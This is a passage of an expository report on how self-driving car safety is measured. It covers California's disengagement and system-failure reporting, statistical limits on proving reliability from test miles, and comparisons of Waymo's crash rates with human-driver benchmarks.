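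Test drivers affect the count too. They started 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, and many had instructions to take over whenever they had any doubt. A company that trains its drivers to be more cautious will report more disengagements even though its tests are safer. Drivers may also become less watchful as the software improves, which could explain some of the decline in takeovers. Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers reacted slightly more slowly to alerts as their company's mileage grew, though the correlation was weak (0.19 at Waymo and 0.11 at Mercedes-Benz).

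Companies also choose where to test. Waymo's disengagement rate rose when it moved much of its driving into San Francisco, as described in the previous section. In a hypothetical case, two firms each drive a million miles, and the choice of roads and the caution of the drivers shift the disengagement rate in the same direction. A takeover counts as necessary if it prevents a crash.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
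|---|---|---|
| City miles | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Necessary takeovers per 100,000 city miles | 10 | 20 |
| Freeway miles | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Necessary takeovers per 100,000 freeway miles | 2 | 4 |
| Total necessary takeovers | 92 | 56 |
| Precautionary takeovers reported | 184 | 0 |
| Reported disengagements per 100,000 miles | 27.6 | 5.6 |

Firm A's software is twice as safe as Firm B's on both kinds of road. Firm A still has a higher overall rate of necessary takeovers because it does most of its driving in the city, where both firms need them more often. It also reports its drivers' precautionary takeovers, which raises its published rate to almost five times Firm B's.

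Section 227.50 required companies to report the type of road for each disengagement, but only the total monthly miles for each car. Without mileage by road type, analysts cannot calculate separate city and freeway rates to correct for differences in roads.

The reports also omit commercial service, because companies don't have to report disengagements under the deployment permit it requires. As a company moves its proven cars and routes into service, their miles drop out of the reports. The remaining test miles probably involve more new software and unfamiliar streets, so a company's reported disengagement rate could rise while its cars as a whole become more reliable. AB 3061, a bill the California Legislature considered in its 2023–2024 session, would have required reports from both testing and deployment.

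### From disengagements to system failures

When the California DMV published the disengagement reports for the last full year, which ended on 30 November 2025, it warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis" across companies (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026).

California had first tried to fix the reports. The crossed-out passages in the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) show a plan from April 2025 for monthly disengagement reports with fixed categories of cause, exact locations, vehicle identification numbers and software versions. Companies would have had to report disengagements regardless of what their simulations predicted. The plan would have addressed several of the problems above, as well as the missing software versions that hampered Jäger and colleagues.

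Some commenters on the plan wanted to replace disengagement reporting altogether. They argued that companies would spend much effort reporting routine events unrelated to safety. The California DMV accepted this argument in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* and later wrote that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They replace the disengagement report with four new reports.

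| Report | What the company records | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that stop and need a human driver, on the spot or remote, to move them | Driverless testing, and deployment |
| Hard braking | A loss of at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing |
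| Mileage | Miles driven in self-driving mode each month | Testing and deployment |

Companies must also file collision reports in the federal format. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue notices for traffic violations by self-driving cars, and the manufacturer must respond to each notice within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

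The new record is clearly better in some ways. It covers commercial driving, including the mileage, and it records immobilisations, which can be serious even without a collision. Companies have to note whether the stopped car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.

Hard braking is the least open to interpretation, because instruments can measure it. But the 35 mph threshold excludes many of the city streets where self-driving cars have had trouble. All the accidents that Banerjee and colleagues studied happened at low speed near intersections on urban streets. A count of hard braking also leaves out cases where a car should have braked hard and didn't.

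The report on system failures comes closest to the old disengagement report. It excludes precautionary takeovers, and companies can no longer use a simulation to excuse a failure. But companies still have to decide what counts as a failure. The rule defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases of degraded performance. Suppose a car predicts that a cyclist will give way, but the cyclist keeps going and the test driver brakes. The prediction was wrong, although every sensor worked and the software ran without an error. One company could report this as a system failure, while another could call it a precautionary takeover by an alert driver.

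Cases like this may make up most of the record. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, in which 14% clearly involved a software, hardware or other system fault. Another 69% involved what engineers call insufficiencies, where the system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as when it misses an object or predicts the wrong path. If companies report only faults, the new count could be about a sixth of what it would be if they reported both. The regulator can ask for sensor data and camera footage from any failure a company reports, but it will find it harder to check the takeovers that companies leave out.

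The required fields for a system failure are its time, location and cause. They don't include the car's identity or software version, both of which were in the abandoned plan. Analysts can still calculate a failure rate for a whole fleet, but they can't compare cars or see whether an update made failures more frequent.

### The case for keeping the old series

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, defended disengagement reports in 2018 as "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The group wanted similar disclosure to continue once the cars went into public use. Companies also drew attention to their disengagement figures when the figures were good. In 2019, for example, Waymo publicised a 50% reduction in its disengagement rate.

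The better argument for the reports is that takeovers are much more common than crashes. A company may drive for months before a change in its software shows up in its crash record. Even a precautionary takeover records a moment when a trained driver didn't trust the car. If a company keeps its instructions, reporting policy and routes roughly constant, a jump in its takeover rate is an early warning that something has changed. Most of the distortions above make it unfair to compare one company with another, but they matter less when comparing a company with itself a few months earlier, which is how the models in the previous section used the data.

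Publishing disengagement counts gave companies a reason to discourage takeovers. A test driver who hesitates to protect the company's numbers puts other people at risk. The regulator could have reduced this pressure by collecting the reports without publishing rankings, though journalists and investors would probably have compiled their own if the data were public.

The DMV was right that the old rates couldn't rank companies by safety, but it went too far in dismissing the reports altogether. Its own 2025 plan would have kept the series and improved it. Even one year of collecting both kinds of report would have shown how many of each company's disengagements counted as system failures, so analysts could have connected the two series. Instead, the duty to report system failures and mileage began in late August 2026 at the earliest, 120 days after the rules took effect. The last published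 disengagement data end nine months before that date.

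## How much operation with few or no failures supports a claim

Disengagements are common enough that statisticians can estimate their rate and trend. Fatal crashes are so rare that a company testing self-driving cars may have none to count, in which case its evidence is the miles its cars have driven without one. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of miles and on what engineers had reason to believe about the cars beforehand.

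### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has a constant probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal failure is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record over n miles would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

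In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this bound to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10^−8, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. But a fleet of 2,000 cars would take about seven and a half months at the same pace, and Waymo's commercial service now accumulates miles much faster than the test fleets of 2016 did.

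A larger fleet doesn't improve a car's chance of passing the test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, it would need to be about 13 times as safe. One death in n miles raises the 95% upper bound on deaths per mile from 3/n to 4.74/n, which increases the distance needed to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver to 435 million miles.

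*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), a reply to the RAND report on a system-safety mailing list, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal, so a million crash-free miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, might be enough. But this assumes that crashes of self-driving cars are about as likely to be fatal as other crashes. A car that avoids most minor crashes but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at speed could have a low crash rate and a high death rate. The cars of the time also could not drive a million miles without a crash. Google's had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though seven were too minor to require a report to the state.

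### Proving a 20% improvement

Kalra and Paddock also asked how much driving it would take to measure a failure rate to within 20%, and to show that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers. The last row of the table gives the driving needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference if the cars really are 20% safer.

| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
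|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing a 20% improvement takes 40 times as many miles as the zero-failure test because it requires distinguishing two similar death rates. If human drivers cause H deaths per mile, they would cause Hn deaths in n miles, and the safer cars would cause 0.8Hn. The gap is 0.2Hn, but the cars' count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8Hn). For 95% confidence, the gap has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which requires an Hn of about 54. That takes 5 billion miles, in which the cars would kill 43 people on average.

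Even then, the study would have only a 50% chance of success, because the cars' count is about as likely to be above its average as below it. Raising the chance to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 2.487, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles and the cars' average number of deaths to 99. The gap grows in proportion to the miles, but the standard deviation grows only with their square root, so a smaller improvement takes far more miles to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

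These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock point out that drivers don't report many of their crashes, and that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. By the time a fleet had driven 11 billion miles, the rate it had to beat would probably have changed.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

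A common requirement for airliner systems is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. This is about 270 times lower than the death rate from human driving, which is about 2.7 × 10^−7 per hour, assuming a speed of 25 mph. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody can show by testing that complex software meets such a requirement.

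Their calculation starts with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer should put the probability of another t failure-free hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. An observer who wants even odds that the software will run for 10^9 hours without failure must first watch it run that long without failure, which takes about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 114 years.

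Finding and fixing faults during a test helps less and less as the test goes on. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults can cause failures extremely rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

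They found other kinds of evidence too weak to close the gap. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should give the eleventh only an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough. Engineers can have several teams write the same program separately and compare the outputs, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may omit something that matters.

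Very reliable software can still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence came from many switches already in service. When designers can't wait for such evidence, they can rely less on the software. British guidelines for nuclear power stations assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so a plant also needed separate protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

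### Conservative Bayesian inference

A short test can still support a strong claim if there is good evidence from elsewhere. Bayesian statistics combines that evidence with the test results. An analyst starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. The analyst then multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that rate would produce the observed record, and rescales the results so they add up to one. But few engineers could justify a complete prior, so they fill in some details for mathematical convenience. When a record contains few or no failures, those details can determine the result.

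*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires an engineer to state only part of a prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applies it to self-driving cars. The engineer states a goal and a level of confidence that the cars meet it, such as 90% confidence that they are at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method reports the lowest confidence in the claim that any of these priors gives after the test.

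Suppose the claim is that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, and there have been no deaths. The worst prior then has only two possible death rates. It puts the 90% exactly at the human rate, because a lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so increase confidence in the claim. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because cars that barely fall short of the claim are more likely to have a clean record than cars that are less safe.

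The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1. A car with the human fatality rate would drive 69 million miles without a death with probability 0.47, and a car that met the goal would do so with probability 0.99. A record of no deaths over that distance therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.47, or 2.1, and raises them to 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. The distance is a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock required.

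With only 10% prior confidence in the goal, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. With 50%, it is 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, and with 95%, no driving is required. In the 69-million-mile example, a car no safer than a human driver would pass almost half the time, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a source for such a prior. A car might have a simple safety subsystem that brings it to a stop and doesn't use machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. They could then look at how many similar subsystems, verified the same way, turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The approach is sensible, but 90% confidence that a car is 100 times as safe as a person is a lot to establish before the car has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that justifying priors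 this strong needs more research.

A death makes the result much more pessimistic. The worst prior then has its 90% at the lowest rate the engineer considers possible, instead of at the goal, because a death is least likely at that rate. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death per 10^15 miles, to allow for hardware failures such as a burst tyre. With one death, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to show that the cars match human drivers, compared with 435 million under the standard bound. This requirement depends heavily on the floor, which nobody can measure directly. Raising the floor to one death per 10^12 miles reduces the requirement to about 920 million miles.

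The method is more practical for less demanding targets. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a farm robot fails no more than once in 10,000 miles and wants to claim no more than one failure in 1,000. About 830 failure-free miles would be enough, while the zero-failure bound requires about 3,000. No amount of failure-free driving would support a claim stricter than one failure in 10,000 miles, because the engineer gave no reason to believe the rate is lower than that.

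All these calculations assume that failures in different miles are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, relaxed this assumption for software that decides whether to override a car's driving. If the engineer has some doubt about independence, the confidence their method guarantees rises as failure-free operation accumulates, then falls towards zero. An unreliable system can run for a very long time without failure if easy conditions persist, and in the worst case this becomes a likelier explanation for the clean record than a reliable system.

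Salako and Muhammad also found that conservative methods can give overoptimistic results when a log counts failures without recording their type. For this software, an unnecessary intervention and a missed hazard are both failures, and a bare count doesn't distinguish them.

### Planning a test that allows failures

A company that expects some failures can run a reliability assurance test, in which it decides in advance how long to run the cars and how many failures they can have and still pass. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) designed such tests for disengagements in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*. They based the prior on the same two years of Waymo data that Hong and colleagues used.

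The plans below balance the length of the test against two risks. The consumer's risk is the probability that a system that passes is too unreliable. The producer's risk is the probability that a system that fails is good enough. In the main example, each car drives 210 miles a day. A rate of at least 0.016 disengagements per car per day (one every 13,100 miles) is unacceptable, and a rate of at most 0.013 (one every 16,200 miles) is good enough. All the plans have a consumer's risk of 8.6%.

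| Total car-days | Approximate miles | Disengagements allowed | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | 144,000 | 10 | 18.2% | 63.7% |
| 965 | 203,000 | 15 | 13.8% | 71.0% |
| 1,302 | 273,000 | 21 | 9.9% | 76.3% |

A longer test that allows more disengagements protects the company better at the same consumer's risk. A test that allowed none would be much shorter, but the cars would pass only about a quarter of the time, and 31% of failed tests would be of good systems.

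The low consumer's risk comes more from Waymo's past record than from the test. Cars at exactly the unacceptable rate would average 20.8 disengagements in 1,302 car-days, so they would have about a 57% chance of staying within the limit of 21. Lowering the limit to 13 would reduce that chance to about 5%, but cars at the acceptable rate would then fail almost 80% of the time. The two rates differ by only 19%, so this is again the problem of proving a 20% improvement. Telling them apart without a prior would take about 8,900 car-days by Kalra and Paddock's formula.

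This makes the plans reasonable for a company whose new cars closely resemble its old ones. The same limits would offer much less protection if applied to a newcomer with no record, or to Waymo after a major redesign.

### Whether miles still count after an update

Developers keep changing the software while the cars accumulate miles, so 275 million miles driven by a dozen versions are arguably weak evidence about the thirteenth. Salako and Muhammad accept this limitation and apply their results only between significant updates.

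Zhao and colleagues' answer is to carry over part of the evidence. They extend conservative Bayesian inference to two versions of a car and ask the engineer for one more number, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The new version then needs the following failure-free miles to support the same claim:

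| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt greatly increases the number of clean miles an update needs, because under the worst prior, the old version was almost perfect and the update ruined it. The old version's clean record makes that possibility more likely, so beyond a certain point, more clean miles on the old version increase the number that the new one needs. At 99% confidence, each update would require about twice the distance that all of California's test cars with drivers covered in the year to November 2025.

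With 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old version, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, which seems absurd. It needs more because the old version started with 90% confidence that it met its safety goal, while the new one has only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse. If engineers can justify 90% confidence for the new version too, they would do better to start afresh and drive 69 million miles.

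Engineers could also keep the safety subsystem fixed while they update the rest of the car. If that subsystem prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate might stay roughly constant, and the miles driven before the update would still count as evidence. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because an update changes the situations that the subsystem has to handle. For example, a subsystem that reliably stops the car for obstacles ahead won't help much if the new software makes the car drift out of its lane.

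Zheng and colleagues based a second set of tests on growth models, which treat updates as repairs that gradually lower the failure rate. In one plan, five cars each drive 200 miles a day for 157 days and pass with up to 11 disengagements, with a consumer's risk of 12.6%. But the claim covers the average rate over two years, so the rate for most of that period has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Waymo's disengagements jumped in 2021, which shows how badly such an extrapolation can go wrong.

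Zhao and colleagues see a more limited use for growth models, as a source of priors for conservative Bayesian inference. For that use, predictions made from a growth model with 99% confidence would have to be right about 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels.

A company can also release an update in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and two colleagues that limits the first stage to a small amount of driving, then allows more as failure-free driving accumulates. A bad update would then do less harm before anyone noticed it, although the company would still need some prior confidence in the update to justify the first stage.

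## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Deaths are too rare to measure a fleet's safety well until it has driven hundreds of millions of miles, but injury crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities and is one of the few operators to publish its driverless mileage, which had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. On its safety dashboard, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That figure is based on only three such Waymo crashes, and it compares crashes the company reported to a regulator with human crashes recorded by police.

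### The federal crash file

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems such as Waymo's, which do all the driving, usually only in certain areas or conditions. It also covers driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person watches the road.

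NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) defined a crash as any impact with a road user or property that caused, or allegedly caused, damage, injury or death. It set no minimum amount of damage for automated driving systems. Companies had one day to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was involved. They had until the middle of the following month to report other crashes.

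A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Otherwise, a crash would not count if the system handed control to a person one second before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) defends the 30-second window on the grounds that handovers take time and can leave people confused about who is driving. The rule matters less for a taxi with no driver to take over.

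NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed which crashes companies with automated driving systems must report.

| | From June 2021 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most severe crashes | One day | Five days |
| Minor damage | Any amount | Over $1,000, or any amount if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle |
| Crashes that concern two companies | Both report | Usually only one reports |

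Counts of minor crashes from before and after the new threshold aren't directly comparable. If a driver bumped a stationary Waymo and did $500 of damage, the crash had to be reported before June 2025, but it no longer does. The number of reports could therefore fall without any change in how the cars drive.

Some minor injuries may also be missing from the data. NHTSA writes that companies must still report such bumps if they cause an injury, but its order lists only injuries that send someone to hospital. Under that wording, Waymo wouldn't have to report a bump if the other driver complained of neck pain and went home. The dashboard describes every alleged injury as reportable, so Waymo presumably still reports these cases. Its advantage in injury crashes was also no larger in 2026 (82%) than in 2023 (85%).

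The crash record for driver assistance in private cars is much less complete than Waymo's. On its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Consumer Reports (2026) urged the agency to make sure no serious incident goes unreported for this reason. Waymo owns its taxis and records every trip with many sensors, so it is unlikely to miss a crash that injures someone.

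### Building a human benchmark

Human drivers don't report crashes to NHTSA, so their crash rate has to come from police reports. In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared that rate with the crash rate over Waymo's driverless miles up to January 2025. To calculate the human rate, they counted the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways, and divided by the miles that such vehicles drove on the same kinds of road.

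The comparison uses crashed vehicles per mile because counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A Waymo that collides with somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

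The next step is to adjust for where Waymo's taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles, but if Waymo does four fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2. Waymo's researchers make this adjustment with a grid of small areas, weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles Waymo drove there.

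The last step adjusts for crashes that are not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers multiply the human injury-crash rate by 100/68, or about 1.47. On the current dashboard, Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes with this correction and would have about 74% fewer without it. Because the estimate is national and reporting varies by location, the correction could be too large or too small for any one city. The researchers don't apply it to airbag or serious-injury crashes. If some of those also go unreported, the human benchmark for them is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

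Waymo's record and that of human drivers are too different to compare for the most minor crashes. Companies have had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. A raw comparison with police records would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues tried to compare crashes of every severity in their earlier study of 7.1 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. Three of the six comparisons significantly favoured Waymo and three were inconclusive. Kusano and colleagues advised caution because the number of small crashes human drivers have is not well known.

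The serious-injury count favours Waymo in two ways. A human crash counts as serious if the police record a serious injury or death, but a Waymo crash must also have been reported as serious or fatal in the company's own first report, because Waymo requests police reports only for those crashes. If Waymo first reports a moderate injury and the police later record a serious one, the crash isn't counted as serious. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't get the police report before publishing.

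### Results at 56.7 million and 271 million miles

In the 2025 study, Waymo had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, whether counting crashes with any reported injury, those with an inflated airbag, or those with a suspected serious injury or death. The reduction in serious injuries was 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

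The researchers also sorted the crashes into 11 types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest total reduction, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). Waymo also reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than that of human drivers for any of the 11 types. This is weak evidence for the rarer types, because with so few crashes even a doubled rate could go undetected.

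The dashboard extends the comparison to June 2026. It gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, so the expected and observed counts can be calculated. Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82.1%, so human drivers would have had 841 / 0.821, or about 1,024, and Waymo had 183. The intervals below account for random variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

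| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction in injury crashes varies considerably by type. These are the eight largest groups.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
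|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. A self-driving car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car ahead, and it might make being hit more likely if it brakes unexpectedly. An independent study of Waymo's crashes, described below, found that other cars rear-ended Waymos about 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The estimate is based on 13 such crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so unexpected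 braking is probably not a large problem.

### What three serious crashes can support

At the end of March 2026, after more than 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which was 47 fewer than the benchmark. That means about 50 expected and 3 observed. The interval for 3 events comes from the same Poisson formula as in the first section:

lower = χ²(0.025; 6) / 2 = 0.62

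upper = χ²(0.975; 8) / 2 = 8.77

Dividing both ends by 50 gives between 1.2% and 17.5% of the human rate, or a reduction of 82% to 99%.

Three months and about 51 million miles later, the number of serious crashes expected from human drivers had risen to 58, while Waymo's count was still 3. This raised the estimated reduction to 95%, with an interval of 85% to 99%. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have averaged 0.7 serious crashes over those additional miles and had about an even chance of having none, so the larger reduction isn't evidence that the cars improved. Some police reports for the latest months may also have been missing.

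Uncertainty in the benchmark widens the range further, but it can't plausibly remove the difference. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's benchmark, 29 serious crashes would be expected and the reduction would be 90% (70% to 98%). The benchmark would have to be 6.6 times too high before the interval included no reduction. Even a few missed Waymo crashes would matter, because only three were recorded. Three more would double the count and lower the reduction to 90% (77% to 96%).

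### An independent count

Waymo's researchers chose the benchmark and the adjustments, so outside checks matter. Waymo publishes its mileage and the federal report number of every crash it counts, which lets others repeat the calculation. A company that hides a reportable crash also risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day.

Waymo's researchers add unreported crashes to the human total. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), instead removes from the automated cars' total the crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported.

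The three researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 for all companies that run highly automated cars. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, and two more whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if it had involved an ordinary car. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

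They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and treated both groups, only 22% of all the crashes, as comparable with those in police files. The method is subjective, but the answers broadly matched the federal records, which mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of those coded no.

Of the 159 crashes that counted, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a 68% reduction (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's mileage is distributed differently across the cities than human drivers' mileage, but weighting each city by Waymo's mileage lowers the reduction only slightly, to about 67%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human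 rate, but it had only two crashes there.

For injury crashes, the IIHS study and the dashboard reach almost the same overall reduction from very different rates.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas, Waymo's dashboard | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| All areas, IIHS | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% |
| San Francisco, Waymo's dashboard | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
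| San Francisco, IIHS | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% |

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is more than five times the IIHS figure, though the two cover different periods. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its taxis drive. The IIHS figure is therefore too strict a standard for Waymo's cars, but Waymo's benchmark depends on a model of how risk varies across the city.

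The comparison least favourable to Waymo sets all of its reported injury crashes (0.67) against the IIHS human rate (1.49), and still shows a reduction of 55%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that human drivers often don't report. The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on how the benchmark is built.

The IIHS study isn't fully independent either. It relies on mileage data from Waymo, which NHTSA doesn't collect, and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Waymo's dashboard also quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. Still, IIHS chose its own method and coded the crashes itself.

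### The choice of driver

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the average human driver is a poor standard because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or speeding. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, including those drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate but add that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a service safe.

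A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and no public source provides this. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road, but this doesn't produce a crash rate. If drunk and distracted driving accounted for half of the benchmark's serious crashes and a negligible share of its miles, excluding it would halve the benchmark rate, and the reduction would be 90%, the same as with a benchmark twice too high.

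Professional drivers are another possible standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, and the results were less favourable to the driverless cars. Waymo had only about one million miles of driverless pilot service there at the time, and crash rates that include minor contacts depend heavily on who reports them. The comparison is worth repeating now that Waymo has driven far more miles. Waymo objects that there are no public data on taxi and ride-hail drivers for the full range of crash severities.

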